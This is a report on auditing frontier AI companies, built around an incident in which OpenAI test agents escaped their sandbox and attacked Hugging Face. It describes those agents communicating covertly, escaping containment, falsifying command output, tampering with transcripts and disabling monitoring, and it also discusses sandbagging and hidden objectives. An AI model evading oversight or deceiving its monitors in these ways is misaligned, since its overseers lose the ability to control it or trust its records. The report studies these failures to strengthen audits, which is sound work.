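A system-level audit would have had the best chance of finding the weaknesses that let the agents out, if it had covered the test environment. A security certificate for ChatGPT would not have covered that environment. The White House accord that followed in September covers models that break into computer systems during training, so an auditor hired under it could ask to examine such environments.

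OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, the isolated computers on which the agents worked. The agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about, so a checklist audit would probably have passed the sandbox, and hired attackers might have missed the same flaws. But the agents needed no flaw for the first message board, in May, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the software service, which let them leave files for one another. An auditor could have discovered this by leaving a harmless note from one sandbox and looking for it from another.

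The July repair was too narrow because it blocked only the known routes to the internet. Staff brought the rebuilt service online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet again 47 hours later by a different route. As with a patched jailbreak, follow-up testing needed to include variations of the attack as well as the original.

The monitoring gap would have been easier to find. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not on these tests. Comparing a list of test runs with a list of monitored runs would have revealed the gap without any technical work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors it had in early July might not have done as well, since the company has improved them using what it learned from the incident.

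An alert also has to lead to action quickly. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets and took control of the cluster. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Had that rule applied, and had staff treated this alert as that severe, they would have stopped the tests about two hours before the agents read the secrets. A planted test incident would show whether staff meet the new deadline.

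The reliability of the records is less clear. Among the transcripts they received, Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 in which agents had falsified the output of some commands, although every case they saw was a small and obvious experiment. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different record. To check this, an auditor would have to compare the transcripts with a log the agents could not reach.

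A monitor is also of little use if the agents can turn it off. The secrets that agents read in July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, though OpenAI has not reported that the agents used them. In October, the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). By then, OpenAI had made monitoring central to its repairs. Auditors of those repairs need to test both what the monitors detect and what permissions the agents have over them.

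### Who could stop the tests, and who heard about them

A governance-level auditor would have asked who approved the tests, who could halt them and when the company told outsiders. The published accounts contain only partial answers.

Wijk and colleagues record that OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, but neither they nor OpenAI names the person who approved it or says what that person knew. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July incident were unaware of the message board and of the significance of the agents' communication. Yet one team had noticed board activity in May, and responders had identified the board on 27 June. An auditor who had seen the June incident record and asked for the evidence behind the restart decision could have found this gap in the leaders' knowledge before the attack.

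It is also unclear who had the power to stop a run. On-call staff gave advice in June, but OpenAI has not said whether they could have halted the test themselves. The company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests, but does not prove, that the old rules were vague.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it connected its agents to the break-in, and told the public a day later. But it made that connection nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, so a reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would have made no difference. An auditor would still want to ask about activity in May, when agents used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no link between this and the July attack, but its report does not give the date it discovered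 the earlier activity.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The timeline supports part of that claim, because before the restart, OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicate secretly, reach the internet and take over a shared service. It does not show that the people who approved the restart knew all of this, or that anyone expected an attack on another company.

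Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of withholding details of the full set of incidents. OpenAI replies that it has been transparent and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. If the state's figures are right, an auditor who relied on public disclosures would have known about a third of the incidents at most. Auditors should therefore make the internal incident log one of the first documents they request.

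### An investigation limited to the agents

The outside investigation was in effect an audit after the fact. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and spoke in some depth to nine researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for free.

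OpenAI had originally planned to give the investigators two days, but invited them back twice. The extra time improved the evidence considerably. In the first two days they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked for signs of intrusion. Later they obtained a much larger set and tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. From this they concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board.

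OpenAI had blocked access to the main research model, even for its own researchers, so Wijk and colleagues could not question it or rerun it under different conditions to see what caused the behaviour. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents involved. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Giving a sample of the same transcripts to another company's model would have partly checked Sol's work.

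The agreed scope had seven questions, almost all at the model level. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI added the last question. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. It also excluded the first message boards in May and the access to OpenAI's cluster on 19 July.

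Nearly everything the public knows about the system and governance layers therefore comes from OpenAI, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, as Anthropic could from METR's review of Anthropic's risk report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

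The investigation was narrow in scope but added a good deal. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact wording of the agents' instructions, which the investigators could describe. Each agent had to use one specified flaw and would supposedly fail if it used any other method, so the agents had not simply misunderstood the task. The investigation also corrected the account of the agents' motive, which matters for the repairs because keeping the test's answers off the internet would not have removed their main reason for attacking.

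### Which incidents should trigger an audit

METR wants companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that independent researchers would ideally conduct, or at least review, these investigations. A company adopting this policy would have to decide which incidents count as serious. OpenAI's audit would have begun on 20 July, after the damage, if the trigger were harm to an outsider, but could have begun in late May if forbidden internet access were enough.

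Even the earlier trigger might have come too late by itself. Gomez and colleagues estimate that an ad hoc review takes six to eight weeks, so one that started on 26 May would have finished between 7 July, when the tests restarted, and 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the incident. A review prompted by the June alert would have ended in August. Preventing the attack would have required the auditor to report urgent findings during the review, or OpenAI to suspend the tests until the review was over.

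In early July, OpenAI could have kept only its cyber tests on hold until someone had tried to break out of the rebuilt environment. A narrow pause like this would limit the expense of suspending tests after odd alerts, most of which may turn out to be harmless. After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

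## Auditing the company as a whole: the AVERI proposal

An auditor who examined only ChatGPT in June 2026 could have truthfully reported that its safeguards worked, but would have learned nothing about the internal test agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, and it is their main argument against auditing only one layer. Their paper appeared in January 2026, the same month Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of frontier developers. According to The Decoder, the institute raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

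Under the proposal, an auditor can examine a single product or process, but every conclusion should explain how that part relates to the whole company. The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list missed only incidents that either did not involve frontier AI or did little harm. This is a fair check on familiar harms, but past incidents cannot show whether the list covers catastrophes that have not happened yet.

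### Four kinds of abstraction error

Portfolio blindness means examining the most visible or best-behaved product and treating it as typical. A developer usually runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face agents, for example, would not have appeared on a list of products.

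Configuration drift happens when the company changes the settings around a model after the audit. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a chatbot's classifier stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests. In April, engineers relax it because it keeps blocking chemistry students, and the figure falls to 90 per cent. The model and its name have not changed, but ten times as many dangerous requests now get through.

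Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a company might have one agent that can read customer records but cannot contact anyone outside the company, and another that can send emails but cannot see the records. An auditor could test each agent on its own and find no way to leak data. But if the agents share a folder, the first can leave records there for the second to send.

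The fourth error, boundary mismatch, is judging a company's security by its public product when the model weights on a research cluster are poorly protected. Someone reading a narrow security certificate might make this error. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen.

These examples show that a partial audit can mislead, but not how often it does. Because the error lies in what people infer from the report, an auditor can prevent some of it by stating plainly what the audit left out. That may not be enough, because people who rely on an audit often see only that the company passed. The executive at Equifax's UK subsidiary who trusted the parent company's security certificates had never read the reports behind them.

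### Three lenses instead of three layers

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine a company through three lenses: models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. These lenses divide a company differently than the three layers of Gomez and colleagues do.

| Subject of the audit | Layer in Gomez and colleagues | Lens in Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
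| What a model can do and tends to do | Model | Models and systems |
| Classifiers | Model | Models and systems |
| User logins and access controls | System | Models and systems |
| Incident response | System | Governance |
| How many chips the company has and what they are doing | No separate place | Computing hardware |
| Release decisions | Governance | Governance |

Putting models and the systems around them in one category ends the argument about where classifiers belong. It also makes gaps easier to hide, because an auditor could test a model extensively, barely examine the monitoring, and still claim to have covered "models and systems". The older division between model and system is more useful for planning an audit.

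The proposal's main addition is the hardware lens, which relies chiefly on compute accounting, or tracking how a company uses its computing power to check that it did what it says it did. In outline, an auditor would estimate how much computing the company's chips could have done over a period, then subtract the training runs, experiments, customer use and internal use in its records. Any remainder could be an undisclosed training run or internal deployment. It could also result from poor record-keeping, which matters because it suggests that the company does not fully understand its own activities.

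The accounts would have to be very accurate. Suppose a company has a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and its records account for 97 per cent of their work over 90 days. The remaining 3 per cent comes to about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly enough to train a model that meets the Illinois Act's threshold of 10²⁶.

Compute accounting also misses anything that needs little computing power. An engineer can switch off a classifier or carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick without leaving a noticeable gap in the accounts. In the Hugging Face case, the records might have led an auditor to a large test on an unfamiliar model, but OpenAI already knew about the test and didn't know what the agents were doing.

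Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that compute accounting is technically difficult and that less thorough audits will probably have to take the company's figures on trust. For now, then, examining a company's hardware is more useful for raising questions about unfamiliar models than for proving that there are none.

### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

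| Level | Duration | Main access | Main methods | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with classifiers on or off; some internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities, brief attacks on safeguards, interviews with key staff | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use, decision records, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, longer attacks, comparing decisions with policy | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
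| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, training data, internal safety messages, any process or decision | Automatic monitoring, reviewing major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, physical sites at short notice | Checking the hardware itself, surprise inspections, several independent audit teams | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

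Scope grows with each level. At AAL-1, the auditor can comment on how the company handled one system but has little basis for assuming that the company treats its other systems the same way. At AAL-2, the auditor looks at company practices more broadly and confirms that the audited model is the one customers are using, but still has to assume that the areas sampled are typical. At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it.

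The levels also differ in how much the auditor trusts the company. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. An AAL-2 auditor can catch carelessness or a flattering selection of test results, but probably not sustained concealment. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment, though a company that had tampered with the monitoring equipment might still escape detection. Only AAL-4 is designed to rule out significant deception by a well-funded company with a strong motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

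The technology for AAL-4 barely exists. One promising method, the zero-knowledge proof, would let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else, but it needs too much computing to be practical at this scale. Anthropic and UK AISI have tested a secure environment in which neither the evaluator nor the company sees the other's secrets, but only with small systems not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues therefore also suggest simpler measures, such as rewards for employees who report undisclosed computing.

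At every level, an audit conclusion should expire when its assumptions stop being true. A certificate would name the model version, safety settings and products it covers, and the auditor would withdraw or downgrade it after a material change. This would deal with the relaxed classifier in the earlier example if everyone agreed that the change was material, but there is not yet agreement on what counts as a material change for AI.

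The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies, yet an AAL-1 audit examines one system and is open to several of the abstraction errors described in the paper. The label is meant to protect readers by showing how little the auditor could see, but it will do so only if they know what the levels mean.

### Breadth against depth

The scale also assumes that audits become broader and deeper together. A planner with a fixed budget usually has to choose between the two.

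Suppose a company has ten areas, one of which contains a serious fault, and an auditor has 100 working days. Ten days in the right area give a 40 per cent chance of finding the fault, and 100 days make finding it almost certain. If the auditor has no idea where to look, spreading the days evenly gives a 40 per cent chance of finding it, while spending them all in one area gives about 10 per cent. Auditing a single area does better only if the chance that the fault is there is more than 40 per cent.

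This favours breadth, but it assumes that ten days are enough to find a fault. They often are. OpenAI's unmonitored test runs, for example, would have taken an afternoon to find. Other faults take much longer. The auditors in the sandbagging experiment spent about 20 working days and still misjudged most of the models. If a fault takes at least 30 days to find, the broad audit will miss it, while an auditor who spends about 33 days in each of three areas has up to a 30 per cent chance of finding it.

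The two kinds of audit also support different claims when the auditor finds nothing. Suppose the chance that the company had a serious fault somewhere was 20 per cent before the audit. In the first version of the example, a clean result lowers this to 13 per cent if the audit was broad and 18 per cent if it was narrow. The narrow auditor can be almost certain about one area, which may be all that a customer of one product needs. A board responsible for the whole company learns more from the broad audit, but the remaining risk is still a concern.

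So a broad, shallow audit gives more confidence about a company when its faults are easy to find, and less when they are well hidden. Since the AAL scale cannot express this difference, an audit report should state the time and access auditors had for each area alongside the level. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to change the scope during the audit, which would let them start broadly and go deeper where the records do not match.

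### The developers' narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum sees a smaller role for outsiders. Its report on third-party assessments does not cover what it calls "broader AI auditing practices" or checks on regulatory compliance. The Forum considers outside assessment one way to build confidence in claims about a model and its safeguards, and thinks it can complement but not replace a company's internal processes and governance.

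In the Forum's account, developers bring in outsiders at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. For a model far from a danger threshold, an outsider may only need to confirm some of the company's own work. For a model near or past the threshold, outsiders might also test the company's claims with their own methods. Some assessors only supply expertise or extra staff for the company's own tests, which the Forum acknowledges has less to do with evaluating safety claims.

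There are good practical reasons to limit the assessor's role. Even repeating a company's test is difficult. The assessor needs an almost identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and may still get different results because the model's answers vary from run to run. Experts are also scarce, so it makes sense to send them to the most dangerous models first.

The weakness is that the company's own tests determine which models count as dangerous. If its testers write poor prompts and underestimate a model, that model will get the lightest outside check. A model-by-model approach would also be unlikely to reveal that a company had left some test runs unmonitored, or had restarted them without telling the right people about earlier incidents. The Forum represents the companies being examined, so it has an interest in limiting outside checks, and many contributors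 to the AVERI paper have an interest in expanding them.

The two positions have moved closer as models have improved. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyber capability, so even the Forum's approach now suggests a need for outside testing with independent methods.

### Evaluators inside the companies

No audit publicly labelled AAL-2 seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although the paper predicted that such audits would become possible by mid-2026. AVERI did not set out to become an auditor itself, but in *The Launch of AVERI* Brundage mentioned plans for some pilot audits, intended to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

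The main progress came from the developers. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. The AVERI paper had suggested embedded auditors as a simple way to keep findings up to date, noting that US regulators use them at nuclear power plants and the most important banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

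Anthropic gave METR staff employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It explains that some safety information is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so Anthropic gives evaluators deep access and has them report their evidence and conclusions.

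OpenAI signed up four organisations in November for pilots that each cover a much narrower subject. The table draws on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Extent |
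|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | One training run, the largest of its kind so far |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

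Apollo's pilot resembles AAL-2 in duration and access. The team will have access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and will talk with researchers. But an AAL-2 auditor also examines company practices more broadly, and the stated subjects of the four pilots don't include release decisions or the security of the weights. The pilots are narrow, deep audits, which the AAL scale doesn't describe well.

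NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

Under the rule on conversations, Apollo may not publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some of the best evidence about how a company really makes decisions comes from its staff, so OpenAI could keep an important finding out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo may, though, state that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

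Any embedded evaluator, including METR's team at Anthropic, risks becoming reluctant to criticise the people around it. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Embedding could affect the test results. Transluce reported in August that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to give more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. An evaluator using a staff account might therefore see better behaviour than a customer would. Repeating some tests from an ordinary account would show whether the type of account made a difference.

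### Who can do the work, and who pays

Apollo's pilot will take 24 person-months to study one kind of risk at one company. Covering the AVERI paper's four kinds of risk at the same depth at five developers would take 480 person-months, or 40 people working for a year, if the teams shared no work. Finding 40 people who understand frontier models and have no stake in the companies is much harder than finding 40 financial auditors, since many of the experts own shares in those companies.

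Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone who owns shares in a company from leading its audit, but would let shareholders work on the audit in other roles if they disclosed their holdings. A lead auditor could bring in specialists in biology, security or model testing, and a large accounting firm could partner with a small research group. They also suggest training academics, who already have many of the technical skills needed. Brundage and colleagues do not consider a company's internal audit team independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance by itself.

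Auditors need skill as well as access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, responded to the METR arrangement by stressing evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Small auditors may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of being sued over an unfavourable report, so the AVERI paper recommends legal protection for those who work in good faith and follow good practice.

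The audits themselves are cheap by the industry's standards. The paper's very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. These figures exclude the company's own staff time.

Keeping auditors independent of the companies that pay them is harder. In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that an audit firm should not get more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees from one client. A firm with a single $1 million AAL-2 contract would need total fees of about $7 million to $10 million to stay within those limits, which would exclude many small specialists. The AVERI paper acknowledges that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. It calls for someone other than the company to pay for AAL-3 audits, and for progress on new ways of paying by the end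 of 2026.

The largest commitment so far still depends on a developer's money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, which would pay for 200 audits at the AVERI paper's lower price for AAL-2. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

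Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and the AVERI paper calls for audit firms to keep a strict boundary between assurance and consulting. Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, could address part of the concern about independence by publishing the share of its revenue that comes from Anthropic.

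## How to divide audit coverage

Even with more money, evaluators need guidance on what to examine. The eight cases offer some, because what auditors could find depended heavily on the scope that they or the company had set.

| Case | Layers in scope | Access | Finding | What the scope missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit proposal | All three | Whatever the board approves | Model audits cost the most and go out of date fastest | How much risk each audit could uncover |
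| Hidden-objective experiments | Model | From chat alone to weights and training data | Detection varied widely with the tools and the planted fault | Faults from ordinary training; safeguards; decisions |
| Security certificates and government tests | System | Certificates: records inside a chosen boundary. Tests: unreleased safeguards, unprotected models | Certificates confirm that listed controls run; attackers found dozens of weaknesses | Systems outside the boundary; the decision to release |
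| Illinois law and White House accord | Illinois: governance, plus whatever the company promises. Accord: mostly system | Illinois: the "materials" an audit needs. Accord: unspecified | No results yet | Whether the company's own standards are strict enough |
| Equifax | System | Internal auditors with company records | About 8,500 known flaws and a badly designed patching process | Detection of intruders; whether managers finished the repairs |
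| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report | An argument covering all three | The company's internal report only | Risk probably low, mainly because capability was limited | Facts missing from the report; whether internal reviews took place |
| Hugging Face investigation | Model | Six days, about 1,300 transcripts, no use of the main model | Agents attacked mainly to learn how a scorer worked | Monitoring; the restart decision; the message boards in May |
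| AVERI proposal | All three, plus hardware | From one system to the whole company, depending on the level | Partial audits can mislead about the whole | How to trade breadth against depth |

In four of these cases, the audited company set the audit's scope. Companies write the system description for a security certificate and the framework for an Illinois audit. Anthropic wrote the report that METR reviewed, and OpenAI chose the dates that the Hugging Face investigators covered. The full text of that investigation (METR, 2026) adds that the scope excluded whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else. A reader could easily assume that they had attacked no one else.

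An audit plan needs many quick checks and a few long ones. Several of the most important faults took no special skill to find. Anyone could have asked Equifax for its follow-up audit. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe, but the tests ran under reduced safeguards. Hidden goals and deliberate underperformance are much harder to find, and specialists with days of access missed them.

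The eight cases can suggest which mistakes a plan should guard against, and some arithmetic helps show how large those mistakes could be. The cases cannot show how common each kind of fault is, because they are few and were chosen for variety. All numbers in the worked examples and sample plans below are illustrative, not estimates for a real company.

### When an error in one layer hides in another

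Suppose users send a chatbot 10,000 harmful requests. The company believes that the model complies with 2 per cent of them and that the safeguards miss 10 per cent of the resulting answers, so it expects 20 requests to succeed.

| Situation (illustrative) | Model complies with | Safeguards miss | Requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company is right | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| The model's true compliance rate is 10% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
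| Requests that defeat the model also tend to defeat the safeguards | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Both errors at once | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |

A model-level audit could reveal the higher compliance rate only if the auditor brings new jailbreaks. Rerunning the company's prompts would produce 2 per cent again. This illustrates why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of validating the ones a company has selected.

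Neither a model audit nor an ordinary safeguard test would reveal the shared weakness. The model does comply with 2 per cent of requests, and the safeguards may miss only 10 per cent of a standard set of dangerous answers. To find the weakness, the auditor has to collect requests that get past the model and test the safeguards on them. Twenty such requests would be enough. About 2 would get past the safeguards if the company is right, and about 12 if the weakness is shared. An auditor who suspects a shared weakness when 7 or more get through would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time in either case. The 20 requests should use different kinds of jailbreak, because 20 versions of one trick would reveal little more than one would.

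At a compliance rate of 2 per cent, it takes about 1,000 attempts to collect those 20 requests. So the model tests should come first, and the people testing the safeguards should receive every attack that worked. If two firms do the work under separate contracts, both contracts have to require this handover.

A team with time for only one test should attack the whole product as a user would. Over 10,000 attempts, 20 successes would support the company's figure and 100 or more would refute it. But the difference between 100 and 120 successes is too small for the auditor to identify which layer is at fault, so the company would not know whether it needs to retrain the model or build a new classifier.

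A governance-level auditor would not measure these rates, but could discover, probably within days, that the board approved the release based on the figure of 20, that two teams had supplied the percentages separately, and that nobody had tested the layers together. The auditor could also ask how many successes the board was prepared to accept for each type of misuse, since twenty useful answers about a biological weapon could be catastrophic, whereas twenty convincing phishing emails would be a nuisance.

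### What more frequent audits buy

Gomez and colleagues rate how quickly findings lose relevance as high, medium or low. Putting numbers on those ratings makes it possible to compare schedules. Suppose a finding loses half its value every *h* months, so that after *t* months it keeps 2^(−t/h) of its original value. If audits recur every *T* months, the average over the whole interval is:

average freshness = (1 − 2^(−T/h)) / ((T/h) × ln 2)

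A score of 1 would mean that findings were always new.

| Layer (illustrative) | Half-life | Days per audit | Freshness with annual audits | Freshness with more frequent audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 months | 120 | 0.34 | 0.72 (quarterly) |
| System | 12 months | 80 | 0.72 | 0.85 (half-yearly) |
| Governance | 36 months | 40 | 0.89 | 0.89 (still annual) |
| Total auditor-days a year | | | 240 | 680 |

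The faster schedule takes nearly three times as many days. Moving the model audit from once to twice a year takes 120 more days and raises its freshness from 0.34 to 0.54. Moving from twice to four times a year takes another 240 days, which is most of the extra time, and raises freshness by slightly less. A planner who does not have 680 days for the faster schedule could audit every layer twice a year in 480 days, with freshness scores of 0.54, 0.85 and 0.94.

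Even that would be unusual in other industries. Internal auditors there typically review high-risk areas once a year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three years, according to Gomez and colleagues.

The half-lives are guesses, though some evidence supports a short one at the model level. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead. If so, three months may be too long a half-life for a finding that a model is safe, though a finding that it can do something dangerous could stay valid for years.

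### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is audit quality. Every finding starts with a value of 1, even one from a test that misses most hidden goals, so repeating that test every quarter would keep a weak result current. If a longer audit with permission to train the model would catch far more, two deep audits might be a better use of 480 days than four shallow ones.

Audit findings also usually go out of date suddenly. They may hold for months and then stop being accurate on the day of a release. Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Scheduling audits around events, such as the end of a large training run, would often work better than holding the same number on fixed dates.

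The formula measures how old findings are, but not how long a fault lasts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month classifier gap. If an annual audit took place just before such a gap opened, the next would take place just after it closed. An automatic test message sent to the classifier every day might find the problem within a day and take almost no auditor time, if it took the unprotected route.

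Audits also take time to finish. Four auditors sharing 120 days of work need six weeks. With a half-life of three months, a result from the first day loses more than a quarter of its value by the last day. The auditor-days also exclude the hours that engineers and safety staff spend answering questions.

Averages for separate layers make a combined conclusion look more durable than it is. If each score is the chance that a finding still holds, and the layers change independently, the chance that all three findings hold halves every 2.25 months (1/3 + 1/12 + 1/36 = 1/2.25), faster than for the model alone. With annual audits, the average for the combined conclusion is 0.26. This is a further reason to doubt the low decay rating for combined audits.

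### Follow the risk

The formula gives the layers equal weight, but they are rarely equally important. A planner can instead start with the harms the company could cause and identify the evidence relevant to each.

| Risk | Model | System | Governance | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | 10% | 70% | 20% | A list of every copy and everyone who can reach it |
| Misuse by customers | 40% | 45% | 15% | Attacks that beat the model, tried on the safeguards |
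| Misaligned internal agents | 40% | 40% | 20% | A list of all agent runs, compared with the monitored ones |
| Concealment by management | 10% | 25% | 65% | The internal incident log, compared with what the board and public heard |

*Shares of audit time are illustrative.*

For theft of the weights, the model matters mostly because its abilities determine how much protection the weights need. A short capability review can establish the level of protection needed, and auditors should spend the remaining technical time on the copies of the weights, the networks and the people with access.

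An audit of misuse risk needs to split its time nearly evenly between model-level and system-level controls because of the shared weaknesses described above. Governance-level controls get less time, but they include the company's decision on how much residual misuse to accept.

An audit of misaligned internal agents needs to cover the model as well as security controls, so that the auditor knows what the agents tend to attempt. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face attack as agents become more capable. On the system side, the auditor needs records that the agents cannot alter, since Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents in their data showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts.

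Internal use deserves most of this time. Anthropic's risk report argues that some kinds of misalignment are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through use inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a precedent for organising an assessment around this one risk, and it covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

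Concealment differs from the other risks because management supplies much of the evidence, so more interviews with the same executives would add little. The auditor needs sources that management does not control, such as access logs, staff whom the auditor chooses and direct contact with the board. Technical work also helps, because an undisclosed model leaves traces in computing records.

If a company gave the four risks equal weight, the model would get 25 per cent of audit time, the system 45 per cent and governance 30 per cent. In the annual schedule above, the model gets half of the days only because auditing it takes so long. Different weights would change these shares. A planner who repeats last year's audits and budgets is also choosing weights, but without discussing them.

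This approach would have worked only partly in the two incidents. At Equifax, it would have led auditors to the patching system, which they did audit, but the trouble came after that audit. At OpenAI, its success would have depended on whether anyone had listed an attack on another company during testing as a risk. There is less excuse for omitting that risk now, because Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

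### Follow the premise that carries the argument

The rough numbers used earlier for METR's review can help show which parts of the company's safety case most need checking, which a list of risks does not. They are a 5 per cent chance of misalignment, a 2 per cent chance of being able to carry out a catastrophic plan and a 50 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, which multiply to 1 in 2,000.

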